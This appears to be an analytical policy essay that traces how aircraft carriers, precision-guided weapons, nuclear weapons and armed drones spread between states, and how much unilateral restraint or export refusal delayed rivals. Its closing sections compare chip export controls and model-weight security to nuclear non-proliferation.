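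The navy's second handicap came from having gone first. It had designed its early carriers before anyone knew what sustained flying at sea required, and it couldn't afford to replace them. Their limits then shaped its aircraft and tactics, so it was learning, in van Tol's words, "the wrong lessons from the wrong ships", while newcomers could start with better carriers.

British naval aircraft suffered too. The Seafire, a naval version of the Spitfire fighter, had a short range and often crashed on landing. By the end of the war, most air wings in the British Pacific Fleet were flying American planes. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* gives the usual explanation, that the three navies had similar technology but differed in how well their institutions could exploit it.

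This explanation fits Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, but it benefits from hindsight. Britain also had different needs. It expected its carriers to fight within reach of land-based bombers in the Mediterranean, and it gave later ones armoured decks, which proved useful there and against Japanese suicide attacks. The Royal Navy also kept innovating after the war. It developed the angled flight deck, the steam catapult and an optical landing aid, as Hone, Friedman and Mandeles describe in *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier*, and the US Navy copied them.

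### The naval treaties and the dates

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 bound the main naval powers jointly, so it was not unilateral restraint. It capped each navy's total carrier tonnage and held most new carriers to 27,000 tons. It also limited battleships, and it let Japan and the United States each convert two unfinished battlecruisers into 33,000-ton carriers.

Those conversions probably made the first large carriers arrive sooner. Without the treaty, the United States would have completed Lexington and Saratoga as battlecruisers. Van Tol argues that none of the early American carriers would have arrived sooner without the treaties. He also finds no compelling evidence that the country would have built more carriers in the 1920s and 1930s, because defence spending had little political support and battleships might have taken what money there was.

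But he also says that treaty limits left the US Navy with too few carriers to experiment with several at once. These two positions are hard to reconcile fully. If the Navy would not have had more carriers without the treaty, then budgets caused the shortage, not the treaty. At most, the treaties delayed the use of carriers in groups. They did not stop Japan, which was bound by them for most of the interwar period and still formed the First Air Fleet before the Americans had anything comparable.

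By limiting battleships, the treaty freed hulls and money for aircraft carriers, which later replaced them. A state that gives up one military technology may therefore speed up the development of another, both in its own forces and in its rivals'.

### A short list of carrier powers, and China

At least fourteen countries have operated carriers since 1918, and eight now have ships that can fly fixed-wing aircraft. Many of them bought their first carriers, and Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, India and the Netherlands all began with British-built ships. If Britain had refused to sell, it could have delayed these buyers by decades, since most could not have built a carrier themselves. But the United States also provided carriers to France and Spain, and might have found other customers.

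Far fewer countries have learned to fight with carriers in groups. Only Britain, Japan and the United States have done so in a major naval war. Horowitz finds that after 1945 carriers spread much further than carrier warfare, according to the review in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

China joined the list only recently. Its first carrier, Liaoning, which it rebuilt from an unfinished Soviet hull, entered service in 2012, and the Chinese-built Shandong followed in 2019. Kadidal's *China commissions Fujian aircraft carrier* reports that the third, Fujian, was laid down in 2016. It was afloat by June 2022, began sea trials in May 2024 and joined the fleet on 5 November 2025. Fujian launches its planes with electromagnetic catapults, which the American carrier Gerald R. Ford had introduced eight years earlier.

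A year later the crew was still learning to use the ship. *One year on, Fujian carrier pushes toward full combat capability* (Liang and Guo, 2026) quotes Chinese military experts who say it has "basically formed combat capability". To reach full capability, it must launch aircraft continuously at high intensity, land them at night and in rough seas, and share information closely with its escorts. Global Times, the state newspaper that published the article, has little reason to play down Chinese progress, so the list of unfinished tasks is fairly good evidence. Some of these tasks resemble those Reeves worked on in the 1920s.

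China's carrier construction is moving faster than its training. *A New Supercarrier Emerges* (Funaiole, Hart and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite images to track a fourth carrier being built at Dalian. The first hull sections appeared in early 2025, and by October 2026 the ship was about as far along as Fujian had been a year before launch. The Pentagon expects China to aim for nine carriers by 2035. To reach that number, China would have to build at least two at a time and also produce escorts and supply ships for them.

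### Precision weapons and the networks behind them

Laser-guided bombs were already accurate in 1972. Watts, a former Pentagon official who flew combat missions in Vietnam, reports in *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (2013) that the US Air Force used nearly 10,500 of them in Southeast Asia between February 1972 and February 1973, and that more than 5,100 were direct hits. But the crew had to see the target to keep a laser on it.

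Nineteen years later, in the 1991 Gulf War, guided weapons still made up less than 8 percent of the munitions in the American air campaign by Watts's count. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives about 9 percent, which is close to Watts's share once it includes the more than 3,300 guided missiles he leaves out, mostly fired by attack helicopters. The share was roughly a third in NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo and over 60 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US military thus took about three decades to move from a proven guided bomb to air campaigns fought mostly with guided weapons, even though no foreign state was withholding anything from it.

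These percentages can mislead because the number of guided weapons changed much less than their share. Watts's figures imply roughly 15,000 to 20,000 guided weapons in both 1991 and 2003, while the number of unguided munitions fell from more than 210,000 to under 10,000. American forces no longer needed large numbers of bombs for each target.

Weather was one reason for the long wait. In 1991 pilots often gave up laser-guided attacks when smoke or cloud hid the target. The air force responded with the Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM, which steers by satellite signals and works in any weather. It was ready for the Kosovo war, but in small numbers and only on the B-2 stealth bomber, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

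Hitting a building is much simpler than hitting something that moves. Planners can locate a fixed target days ahead. To hit a mobile missile launcher, a force needs sensors that cover a wide area, and communications and command systems that can direct a weapon within minutes. Watts calls this combination a battle network and classes a strike as long-range if it depends on one. By his definition, a drone with operators in Nevada makes a long-range strike when it fires a short-range missile at a Taliban leader, while a stealth aircraft that bombed a Baghdad telephone exchange in 1991 made a short-range one.

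The idea of such a network spread well before anyone could field it. By the early 1980s, Soviet theorists were writing extensively about what they called a reconnaissance-strike complex, and the United States was testing radar-directed missiles against tanks in its Assault Breaker programme. But the Soviet Union was up to a decade behind in the necessary computing, and its economy was failing. The Americans also struggled to build the network. In 1991 they had almost no success against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, even after crews saw them fire. They developed a real-time system only after 2001, while hunting individual insurgent and terrorist leaders.

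Watts judged in 2013 that long-range precision strike was still close to an American monopoly, more than two decades after the Gulf War. He attributed this to the difficulty of the task and other countries' lack of need for it. France and Britain had the technical ability but would not pay for it. Russia had neither the money nor a pressing military reason. Neither explanation involves American restraint, and the Gulf War may even have shortened other countries' delay, because every other military saw what the weapons could do.

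He was asking who could mount large numbers of these strikes in distant regions, which only a country with global commitments would want to do. A country that lags far behind in global reach can still threaten other states with many precise weapons near its own coast. China's short-range ballistic missiles, for example, already threatened Taiwan in 2013.

### Cheaper guidance, more users

Precision-guided weapons themselves became much easier to obtain once guidance was cheap. Watts describes a kit that screws into the nose of an ordinary artillery shell and steers it by satellite. An unguided shell fired 30 kilometres typically lands within about 260 metres of its target, and the kit reduces that to 30 metres. The US Army's target price for the kit was under $3,000, while a modern cruise missile costs more than $1 million. Even if the kit went well over that target, it would still cost far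 less than the missile.

The buyer of such a kit doesn't have to pay for the satellites. The United States could have tried to deny others its Global Positioning System, but the resulting delay would have shrunk each year. Russia had restored its own constellation by 2011, and China and Europe were building theirs. Watts listed ten countries that made short-range precision weapons, including Iran, and wrote that many of them would sell to any state or group able to pay.

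Weaker states and armed groups have repeatedly used guided weapons. Hezbollah hit an Israeli warship with an anti-ship missile in 2006. Russia fired cruise missiles into Syria from the Caspian Sea in 2015, Iranian ballistic missiles struck a base housing American troops in Iraq in January 2020, and Yemen's Houthis began attacking merchant ships with missiles and drones in late 2023. Cheap armed drones have extended this trend.

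By 2015 two analysts at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, where Watts also worked, had concluded that America's adversaries had caught up in guided munitions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *re think the weapons mix* reports their estimate that fewer than half of such weapons might reach their targets against a capable opponent, whereas planners usually assumed nearly all would. Rivals had acquired the weapons, and some ways of defeating them, but not a network that could find moving targets across the world. The analysts' conclusion is therefore compatible with the near-monopoly Watts had described two years earlier.

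Cheap electronics sped up the later spread of precision-guided weapons. The guided share of American air munitions took 27 years after Vietnam to reach about a third, then passed 60 percent within another four years, and the number of foreign producers and users grew over the following decade. However, satellite guidance arrived alongside new wars and tighter rules on civilian casualties, so it can't explain the whole increase. Russia was still slow to follow, and began fitting large numbers of old bombs with satellite-guided glide kits only in 2023, some 24 years after the JDAM's first use in combat.

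### The limits of case histories

The length of a lag depends heavily on which events mark its beginning and end. The table gives several defensible choices.

| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Argus enters service, 1918 | First Japanese and American carriers, 1922 | 4 |
| Argus enters service, 1918 | Mature American carrier warfare, 1944 | 26 |
| Argus enters service, 1918 | China's first carrier, 2012 | 94 |
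| First ship with electromagnetic catapults, 2017 | Fujian, 2025 | 8 |
| Laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia, 1972 | Mostly guided American air campaign, 2003 | 31 |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Another state matches American long-range strike | More than 22 |

China's 94 years is the least informative figure, because for most of that time China was not trying to build a carrier. The reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies doubts that carriers had a single demonstration point, since the ships kept changing and each country adapted them to its own needs. The start date for precision weapons is equally uncertain. Germany sank the Italian battleship Roma with a radio-guided bomb in 1943, and counting from then instead of from Vietnam would add 29 years.

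Historians also tend to study innovations that turned out to matter, and they know who won. Much of the writing on carriers comes from American officers and analysts looking for lessons for their own forces. Van Tol, a US Navy commander, based his article on a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which wanted to understand how militaries adapt to technological change. That purpose encourages a tidy contrast between an American navy that experimented and a British one that did not, though his account may still be right. The two countries also differed in money, threats, geography and organisation, and with so few cases nobody can work out how much each contributed.

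We cannot observe how carriers would have spread if Britain had kept Argus secret, or how precision-guided weapons would have spread without the Gulf War. The closest evidence is Britain's decline in carrier aviation. Britain led the field in 1918 but developed it slowly for the next two decades, though not by design. Japan and the United States did not slow down in response. Both had their own carriers by 1922 and were planning against each other, and by the late 1930s both had overtaken the Royal Navy. A British pause a few years earlier, when both were still collecting British plans and advice, might have delayed them longer.

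## Nuclear weapons: the timeline and the statistical studies

The spread of nuclear weapons is easier to date than that of carriers or guided bombs, because a test explosion shows that a state has a working device. Few states have tried to build one, so scholars have studied almost every attempt closely. Eight states first tested a fission device between 1945 and 2006.

| State | First test | Years after the previous state |
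|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 3.1 |
| France | February 1960 | 7.4 |
| China | October 1964 | 4.7 |
| India | May 1974 | 9.6 |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 24.0 |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 8.4 |

The average gap is almost nine years, but the table leaves out bombs that states built without testing. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) dates Israel's first weapon to 1967 and Pakistan's to 1990, eight years before its test. South Africa built six bombs from about 1979 and later dismantled them. If the timeline uses first weapons instead of first tests, the 24-year gap before Pakistan disappears, and the longest gap is the 16 years between Pakistan and North Korea.

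Later programmes often took much longer than the American one, which produced a bomb about three years after the US Army took charge of it in 1942. Pakistan needed 18 years from the launch of its programme in January 1972. North Korea tested a device 26 years after it began building its plutonium reactor. Both knew from the start that a bomb was possible, but they had less money and industry than the United States, and foreign governments were trying to stop them.

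Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counts 17 states that pursued the bomb between 1954 and 2009, using dates compiled by the political scientist Christopher Way. Seven succeeded and eight stopped (Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Iraq, Libya, South Korea and Taiwan). Iran's and Syria's programmes may still have been running when Miller wrote. Four other states, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, seriously considered building the bomb but never took major steps towards it.

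### Fissile material, spies and suppliers

The slowest part of most programmes is making the fissile material, plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium requires a reactor and a reprocessing plant to extract it from the used fuel. Enrichment often relies on centrifuges, metal cylinders that spin at about 300 metres per second and crash if engineers fail to control them. Between 1981 and 1991 Iraq failed with centrifuges, lasers and two chemical methods before settling on electromagnetic separation, and spent billions of dollars without producing a bomb.

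Espionage can supply a bomb design but not the nuclear material. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, sent Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet device was nearly a copy. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that intelligence saved the Soviet Union one or two years. That estimate is consistent with the Soviet Union's 1951 test of a bomb of its own design, which was lighter and about twice as powerful as the first. By Holloway's account, uranium that Soviet teams seized in Germany also saved about a year.

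Perfect American secrecy might therefore have moved the first Soviet test from 1949 to 1950 or 1951. An American decision not to build the bomb could have delayed it for longer. Stalin turned a small research project into a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and without that demonstration he might have kept it small for years. Holloway's estimate leaves out this possible delay because it covers only the loss of stolen information.

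Foreign assistance has saved some states more time than spying saved the Soviet Union. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French tests. Israel assembled its first weapon in 1967. The Soviet Union gave China key parts for its enrichment and reprocessing plants between 1958 and 1960. In the 1980s China gave Pakistan enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant was fully working, which gave the Pakistanis practical knowledge they could not have got from drawings.

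Supplier states began to restrict this trade in the 1970s. The United States wholly or partly succeeded in blocking, or attaching stricter safeguards to, sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. The main exporters also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which since 1992 has required buyers to accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. Of the five countries, only Pakistan built a bomb. But South Korea and Taiwan also depended on American protection, so export controls were not the only thing that stopped them.

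A determined state can sometimes find another route to a bomb. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enrichment, largely in secret. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that an Iraqi bomb in the 1990s would depend on a foreign reactor. By the time of the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon. Miller also cites the physicist Scott Kemp, who showed that a country with modest technical skills could build centrifuges by itself. Most of the countries that did so escaped detection.

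### How hazard analysis works

Most statistical studies of nuclear proliferation use hazard analysis, also called survival analysis. The hazard is the chance that a country without the bomb acquires it in a given year. Researchers build a table with one row for each country in each year, mark the year in which a country gets the bomb, and leave out its later years. They then compare conditions in the marked rows with those in the rest.

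Kroenig's table has 5,901 rows covering 156 countries between 1945 and 2000. Nine states acquired nuclear weapons in that period, and dividing nine by 5,901 gives a country's yearly chance of acquiring them as about 0.15 percent, or 1 in 650. When he restricts the sample to the 18 states with weapons programmes, 398 rows remain, and the chance rises to at most 2.3 percent.

Kroenig uses a Cox model, which leaves this basic chance unspecified and estimates only how much each factor multiplies it. A one-unit increase in a factor with coefficient b multiplies the hazard by e^b. A coefficient of zero means the increase has no effect, 0.69 means it doubles the hazard, and −0.69 means it halves it.

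### What raises and lowers the hazard

In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) compared states between 1945 and 2000, distinguishing between exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons. They found that economic development and outside threats made proliferation more likely, while great-power security guarantees and integration into the world economy made it less likely.

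Jo and Gartzke (2007) divided proliferation into two stages, having a weapons programme and having a weapon. Their *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (2006) explains that a programme has in practice always come before a weapon. Jo and Gartzke measured capacity by counting assets such as uranium deposits, metallurgists and nuclear engineers. Like Singh and Way, they found that proliferation was more likely among threatened states and among more capable ones.

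Horowitz's 2010 book also has an appendix with a survival model of nuclear diffusion, according to Erickson (2011), *Michael C. Horowitz, The Diffusion of Military Power*. Because Horowitz rated the bomb as expensive but organisationally easy to adopt, his adoption-capacity theory implies that money should matter most.

Kroenig borrowed most of Singh and Way's variables and added one for sensitive nuclear assistance. A state receives such assistance if a supplier helps it design a weapon, gives it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helps it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Research reactors, training and missiles do not count. The table gives his coefficients and, in brackets, the factor by which each multiplies the hazard.

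| Factor | All states | States with a programme |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive assistance | 2.09 (8.1) | 1.48 (4.4) |
| Industrial capacity above a threshold | 3.43 (31) | 3.28 (26) |
| Long-running rivalry | 2.38 (11) | 1.52 (4.6), not significant |
| Alliance with a nuclear power | −1.80 (0.17) | −0.83 (0.44), not significant |

These figures are imprecise. Kroenig's standard errors imply a 95 percent range for the effect of assistance of about 2 to 28 times in the full sample, and 1.1 to 17 times among states with programmes. Only three of the nine states that acquired the bomb by 2000 (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received such help. The result held when he dropped any one of them. The estimated effect grew when he compared recipients only with states similar in income, rivalries and alliances, but such matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as how badly a government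 wanted the bomb.

His evidence on Egypt is also inconsistent. He says it failed to build a bomb because no supplier would help, yet his list of cases includes French help with reprocessing in 1980. Seven other recipients on the list, including Japan, Brazil and Libya, have not built a bomb either.

Turning these multipliers into years of delay requires more assumptions. Suppose a state with a programme has a 2 percent chance of success each year without help. Its average wait is 1 divided by 0.02, or 50 years. If help multiplies the chance by 4.4, the wait falls to about 11 years, so withholding help adds about 39 years. Across the 95 percent range for the multiplier, the added delay runs from 6 to 47 years. The averages are this long because the calculation assumes that a programme runs until it succeeds, while many real programmes closed. The studies are therefore much more informative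 about whether denial makes a bomb less likely than about how long it delays one.

### The dispute over civilian help

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary civilian nuclear cooperation spreads weapons. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and to finish them, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk.

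Miller looked instead at states that were building or operating power reactors. They started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51 percent a year, against 0.20 percent for other states. When he counted only operating reactors, the order reversed, with 0.17 percent for states with one and 0.25 percent for states without. After controlling for wealth and industry, he found no clear effect in any of his models. States that pursued the bomb succeeded at similar rates with and without energy programmes, four out of nine against three out of eight.

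Both findings can be right. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed power agreements but never began a reactor, so an agreement is a poor guide to whether a state had a nuclear industry. Miller argues that a real energy programme attracts the attention of intelligence agencies and inspectors, and that sanctions can cripple it because it relies on imported fuel and parts. However, his percentages rest on very few cases. A rate of 0.51 percent represents four programme starts in 780 country-years. In one of his simpler models, leaving out Iran alone made a nearly significant effect clearly insignificant.

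Political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that also inspects nuclear sites. They found that states that received its help with the nuclear fuel cycle (making and recycling reactor fuel) have been more likely to seek nuclear weapons since 1972, according to *Research*, Kaplow's summary of his publications.

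### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Only North Korea has left, and no state has produced a bomb while under the treaty's safeguards, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out. North Korea came close. By 1992, IAEA analysts thought it had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

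Whether the treaty caused this restraint is harder to establish, because governments choose whether to join. Some members never wanted a bomb and would not have built one even without the treaty. Others wanted one but joined under pressure, and inspections then hindered them. Both kinds have reason to say they never wanted one, which makes them hard to tell apart. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, 6 of 13 statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, and the other 7 found mixed results or no significant link.

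Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to solve this by pairing members with non-members that were estimated to be about as likely to join. They put the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members. These figures appear to include states already pursuing the bomb as well as states that have just started, which would help explain why they are so much higher than Miller's. CSIS considers this the most credible statistical estimate available but warns that a government's hidden intentions could still bias it.

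### How well the models predict

In 2016, the political scientist Mark Bell tested 31 variables from this literature. He checked whether each one kept its effect when he changed the other variables in the model, and whether models built on some cases could predict the rest. *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight, 2023) reports that the models predicted poorly and that no variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation. The complicated models did little better than an extremely simple one.

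A weak statistical result does not prove that a factor has no effect. Bell accepts this, and Solingen and Malnight add that researchers often measure the wrong thing. For example, many use the ratio of trade to national income to judge whether a government favours taking part in the world economy. But South Korea's President Park Chung-hee chose an export-led strategy in 1964, when his country still traded little. Solingen has an interest in this argument because her theory explains nuclear decisions by such economic strategies.

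Kaplow's *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) fitted models to one period at a time, tested them on other periods, and found that the factors behind proliferation had shifted. An average over all the years since 1945 may therefore not describe any one period well.

Even the starting data are uncertain because states hide their programmes. Jo and Gartzke, for instance, leave out Australia and Egypt, which Way includes. PNNL, an American government laboratory, tested its own forecasting model against Singh and Way's categories as if they were correct, so any mistakes in those categories would have affected the test.

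### Whose restraint caused the delay

None of these models measures what happens if the leading state decides not to build. The United States had the bomb before anyone could copy it, and its later debate over whether to develop the hydrogen bomb concerned a different weapon. In their introduction to a journal issue on nuclear posture and non-proliferation, Gartzke and Kroenig wrote that few scholars had examined how states' own policies encourage or slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Most of the countries that gave up the bomb were not leaders. When Sweden abandoned the idea, no other country was waiting to copy a Swedish bomb, so its decision could have delayed others only by example.

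The historical evidence is better for refusals to export, which a single state can decide on, but their effects were often modest. The United States cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, although British scientists had helped to build the first bombs, and Britain tested its own six years later. China exploded a bomb four years after Soviet help ended. Both countries already had much of what they needed, and nobody knows how much sooner they would have finished with continued help. Other states turned to new suppliers. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China before it got help from France, and Pakistan received French help in the 1970s and Chinese help in the 1980s.

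Refusals had more force when exporters agreed on them, as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but that is joint rather than unilateral restraint. The nuclear powers were slow to reach agreements with each other. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. Many of the scholars reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) treat its failure as a warning. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

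Within an agreement, one state's conduct can affect others. Kaplow found that between 1968 and 2010, members were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when there had recently been more violations. This is some evidence that one state's restraint encourages restraint in others, but it comes only from states that had already promised each other restraint.

### Chips and fissile material

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the American controls on chip exports that began in October 2022 as the start of a de facto non-proliferation regime for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds similarities between advanced chips and fissile material. Both have civilian and military uses and need large investments, a few suppliers control important stages of their production, and inspectors can count them. But chips are not radioactive, so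 border guards cannot find smuggled ones with a radiation detector.

A shortage of chips also limits a developer more gradually than a shortage of plutonium limits a bomb program. The Nagasaki bomb used about six kilograms of plutonium, and a state with only a tenth of that cannot build such a bomb. A developer with a tenth of the chips can train for longer, settle for a smaller model or look for a more efficient method, so chip controls are more likely to slow a follower than to stop it. But AI chips fall behind within a few years, while plutonium lasts for decades. Tightening chip controls late can therefore still reduce a rival's relative computing power, whereas a late ban on plutonium exports leaves existing stocks as useful as before.

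### Model weights and bomb designs

A thief who steals a bomb design still has years of work to do, unlike one who steals a model's weights (its parameters). The Soviet Union had a description of the American bomb four years before it tested a copy, and spent much of that time obtaining plutonium. A thief can also copy stolen weights for any number of users, while every new bomb needs its own fissile material.

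According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that key ideas in AI research would leak even under security as strict as that at Los Alamos, where the United States designed the bomb, and that rival teams would stay close behind. The nuclear case supports his view that ideas leak, but it also shows that a rival with the ideas may still need years to obtain the materials. How far this applies to AI depends on whether the rival is short of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly argues that anyone evading a ban on AI research would usually need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model to automate the forbidden work, so a government that controlled either one could prevent it.

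### Detection

Nuclear inspectors can often rely on physical measurements. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, they measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) says that no comparable method can reveal a dangerous AI system before it causes harm. Evaluators can show that a model has some ability, but they cannot yet prove that it lacks one.

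Fujimoto and Benz also contrast nuclear infrastructure with AI advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. This understates how visible frontier AI is, because training the largest models takes large data centres with heavy power supplies. Outsiders can see such a site but not what its chips are computing, just as they can see a power reactor without knowing whether it serves a weapons programme. A small cluster running stolen weights is more like a centrifuge plant, which a state can hide.

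### Civilian demand

Civilian demand gave nuclear suppliers influence over their customers. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear energy programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so a government that pursued the bomb risked its electricity supply. Chip exporters have similar influence over countries that cannot make advanced chips. Their influence is weaker in one respect, because chips a customer already owns keep working without further supplies, unlike a reactor, which eventually needs new fuel.

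The commercial market for AI also gives a country under export controls a strong reason to develop its own chips, and customers who will help pay for them. Highly enriched uranium had no comparable market. If controls speed up the growth of a rival's chip industry, the rival will stop needing foreign suppliers sooner, and later controls will buy less time.

Security guarantees are likely to be less effective at preventing the spread of AI than they were with nuclear weapons. An American promise of protection gave allies such as South Korea much of the safety they wanted from nuclear weapons. A country that wants AI for its hospitals, factories and software companies cannot get those benefits from a defence treaty, though reliable access to an ally's models might persuade it not to build its own.

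## Armed drones: adoption data and the effect of withheld exports

For more than a decade the United States had the world's best armed drones and refused to sell them to most of the countries that asked. China then began selling similar aircraft to some of those countries, and in 2020 the United States loosened its export rules. This case comes closer than any other to a natural experiment on export restraint, because American policy and the supply of substitutes changed at different times. It is still far from a clean experiment, because the United States chose whom to refuse, and the countries it refused differed from those it supplied in ways that also affected how soon they would have bought a drone.

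### A missile rule that covered large drones

Most of the refusals followed from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the United States and six other countries set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. It now has 35 members. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes it as informal and voluntary. Members share guidelines but make their own licensing decisions, so the United States was acting unilaterally when it refused an export.

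The strictest part of the rule, Category I, covers any missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to apply "a strong presumption to deny" such exports and to approve them only rarely. They have more freedom over Category II, which includes drones that fly at least 300 kilometres with a smaller load. Because the test is payload and range, an unarmed surveillance drone can fall into Category I. The rule does not cover piloted fighters, even those that carry far more.

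In 1987 it made sense to treat drones as missiles. Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* explains that most drones then flew one-way missions to test missile accuracy or made very short surveillance flights. The MQ-9 Reaper, the larger successor to the Predator, returns to base like an aircraft, but it can carry enough weight far enough to count as a Category I missile. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, which defends the later change in US policy, calls the rule "gravely out of date" for many drones.

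The threshold also gave manufacturers a reason to design around it. Zenko and Kreps (2014), in *Limiting Armed Drone Proliferation*, report that General Atomics, the Predator's maker, produced a Category II version for the United Arab Emirates. In 2005, the Bush administration had tried to update the regime's wording on drones but couldn't get the required consensus. Some officials opposed any rewriting because they feared that an exception for drones would weaken the limits on missiles.

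### Three owners by 2010, eighteen more by 2019

The United States first fired missiles from a Predator in combat in October 2001, in Afghanistan. Israel followed within a few years. Britain received two Reapers in 2007, the first export of armed drones according to Truthdig's *The Global Drone Trade, by the Numbers*, which quotes the Guardian. China began showing journalists what it said were armed drones in about 2009, and by June 2014 it had reportedly sold small ones to the UAE and Pakistan.

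Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, recorded which countries pursued and obtained armed drones each year from 1994 to 2019. Their Majalla article, first published in Foreign Affairs in 2020, gives the totals. Only the United States, Israel and Britain had armed drones before 2011. Between 2011 and 2019, 18 more countries obtained them, and 11 of those bought them from China. Over the same period, the United States exported armed drones only to France.

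Three countries acquired armed drones in the ten years to 2010, and an average of two a year did so afterwards. Chinese sales explain much of the increase, but the seven new owners that did not buy from China still amount to about 0.8 a year, more than double the earlier rate.

These counts depend on definitions. The totals above add up to 21 owners, but the same scholars, Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, count eighteen in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* Counts of armed drones also leave out unarmed drones that help other weapons hit their targets. The Center for the Study of the Drone (2020) describes six ways they do this, so a country that can buy only surveillance drones still gets some of the military benefit.

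### Who wants drones and who gets them

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) used the first systematic data set on the spread of drones and found that both need and capability mattered in whether countries acquired them. Countries facing terrorism or territorial disputes were more likely to seek drones, and technological capacity strongly predicted which countries obtained the most sophisticated models. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes.

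The later study by Horowitz and his colleagues found that from 1994 to 2010 a country's type of government had no significant effect on whether it pursued or obtained armed drones. From 2011 to 2019 non-democracies were significantly more likely to do both, and more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire them. Nine of China's 11 customers were non-democracies in the year they first got the drones. Horowitz and his colleagues attribute the change to China's arrival as a seller, which removed an obstacle for non-democracies in particular. They also found that states seeking status were more likely to pursue armed drones, as theories of prestige would predict.

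The uneven effect is the best evidence that supply mattered. If drones had become cheaper or more useful everywhere, democracies should have bought more too. But there were also wars in Iraq, Syria, Libya and Yemen in the 2010s, and the region has few democracies, so demand may have risen most among the governments China was willing to supply. The study controls for security threats such as terrorism, which partly answers this objection, but a general measure of threat can miss how much a particular government wanted drones.

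### How long refusal delayed each buyer

China's sales of armed drones let several American partners get them without US help sooner than they otherwise could have. A 2015 opinion article in Defense One reported that the United States had turned down Jordan's request for Reapers and that a Chinese sale was already in preparation. Jordan acquired six Chinese CH-4 drones around 2016, according to The National Interest's *You Get What You Pay for with China's CH-4 Drones*. Iraq bought at least four Chinese drones in 2015 after a Predator deal fell through, according to the South China Morning Post's *China fills gap left by US in Middle East military drone market*.

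The table gives an upper limit for the delay in each case, measured from 2007, when the United States first exported armed drones. This assumes that each country wanted them then and would have received them at once.

| Buyer | American response | First armed drones from China | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Refused by June 2014 | Reportedly by June 2014 | 7 years |
| Pakistan | Refused by June 2014 | Reportedly by June 2014 | 7 years |
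| Iraq | Predator deal failed | 2015 | 8 years |
| Jordan | Refused by December 2015 | About 2016 | 9 years |

The true delays were almost certainly much shorter. Iraq's need became urgent only in 2014, when Islamic State overran much of the country, so few of its eight years can count as delay. American approvals are also slow. Janes' *Qatar frustrated by slow US response to MQ-9B request* reports that in October 2021 Qatar had been waiting more than a year for an answer to its request for four drones. If the United States had approved Jordan's request in 2015, the American drones might not have arrived before the Chinese ones.

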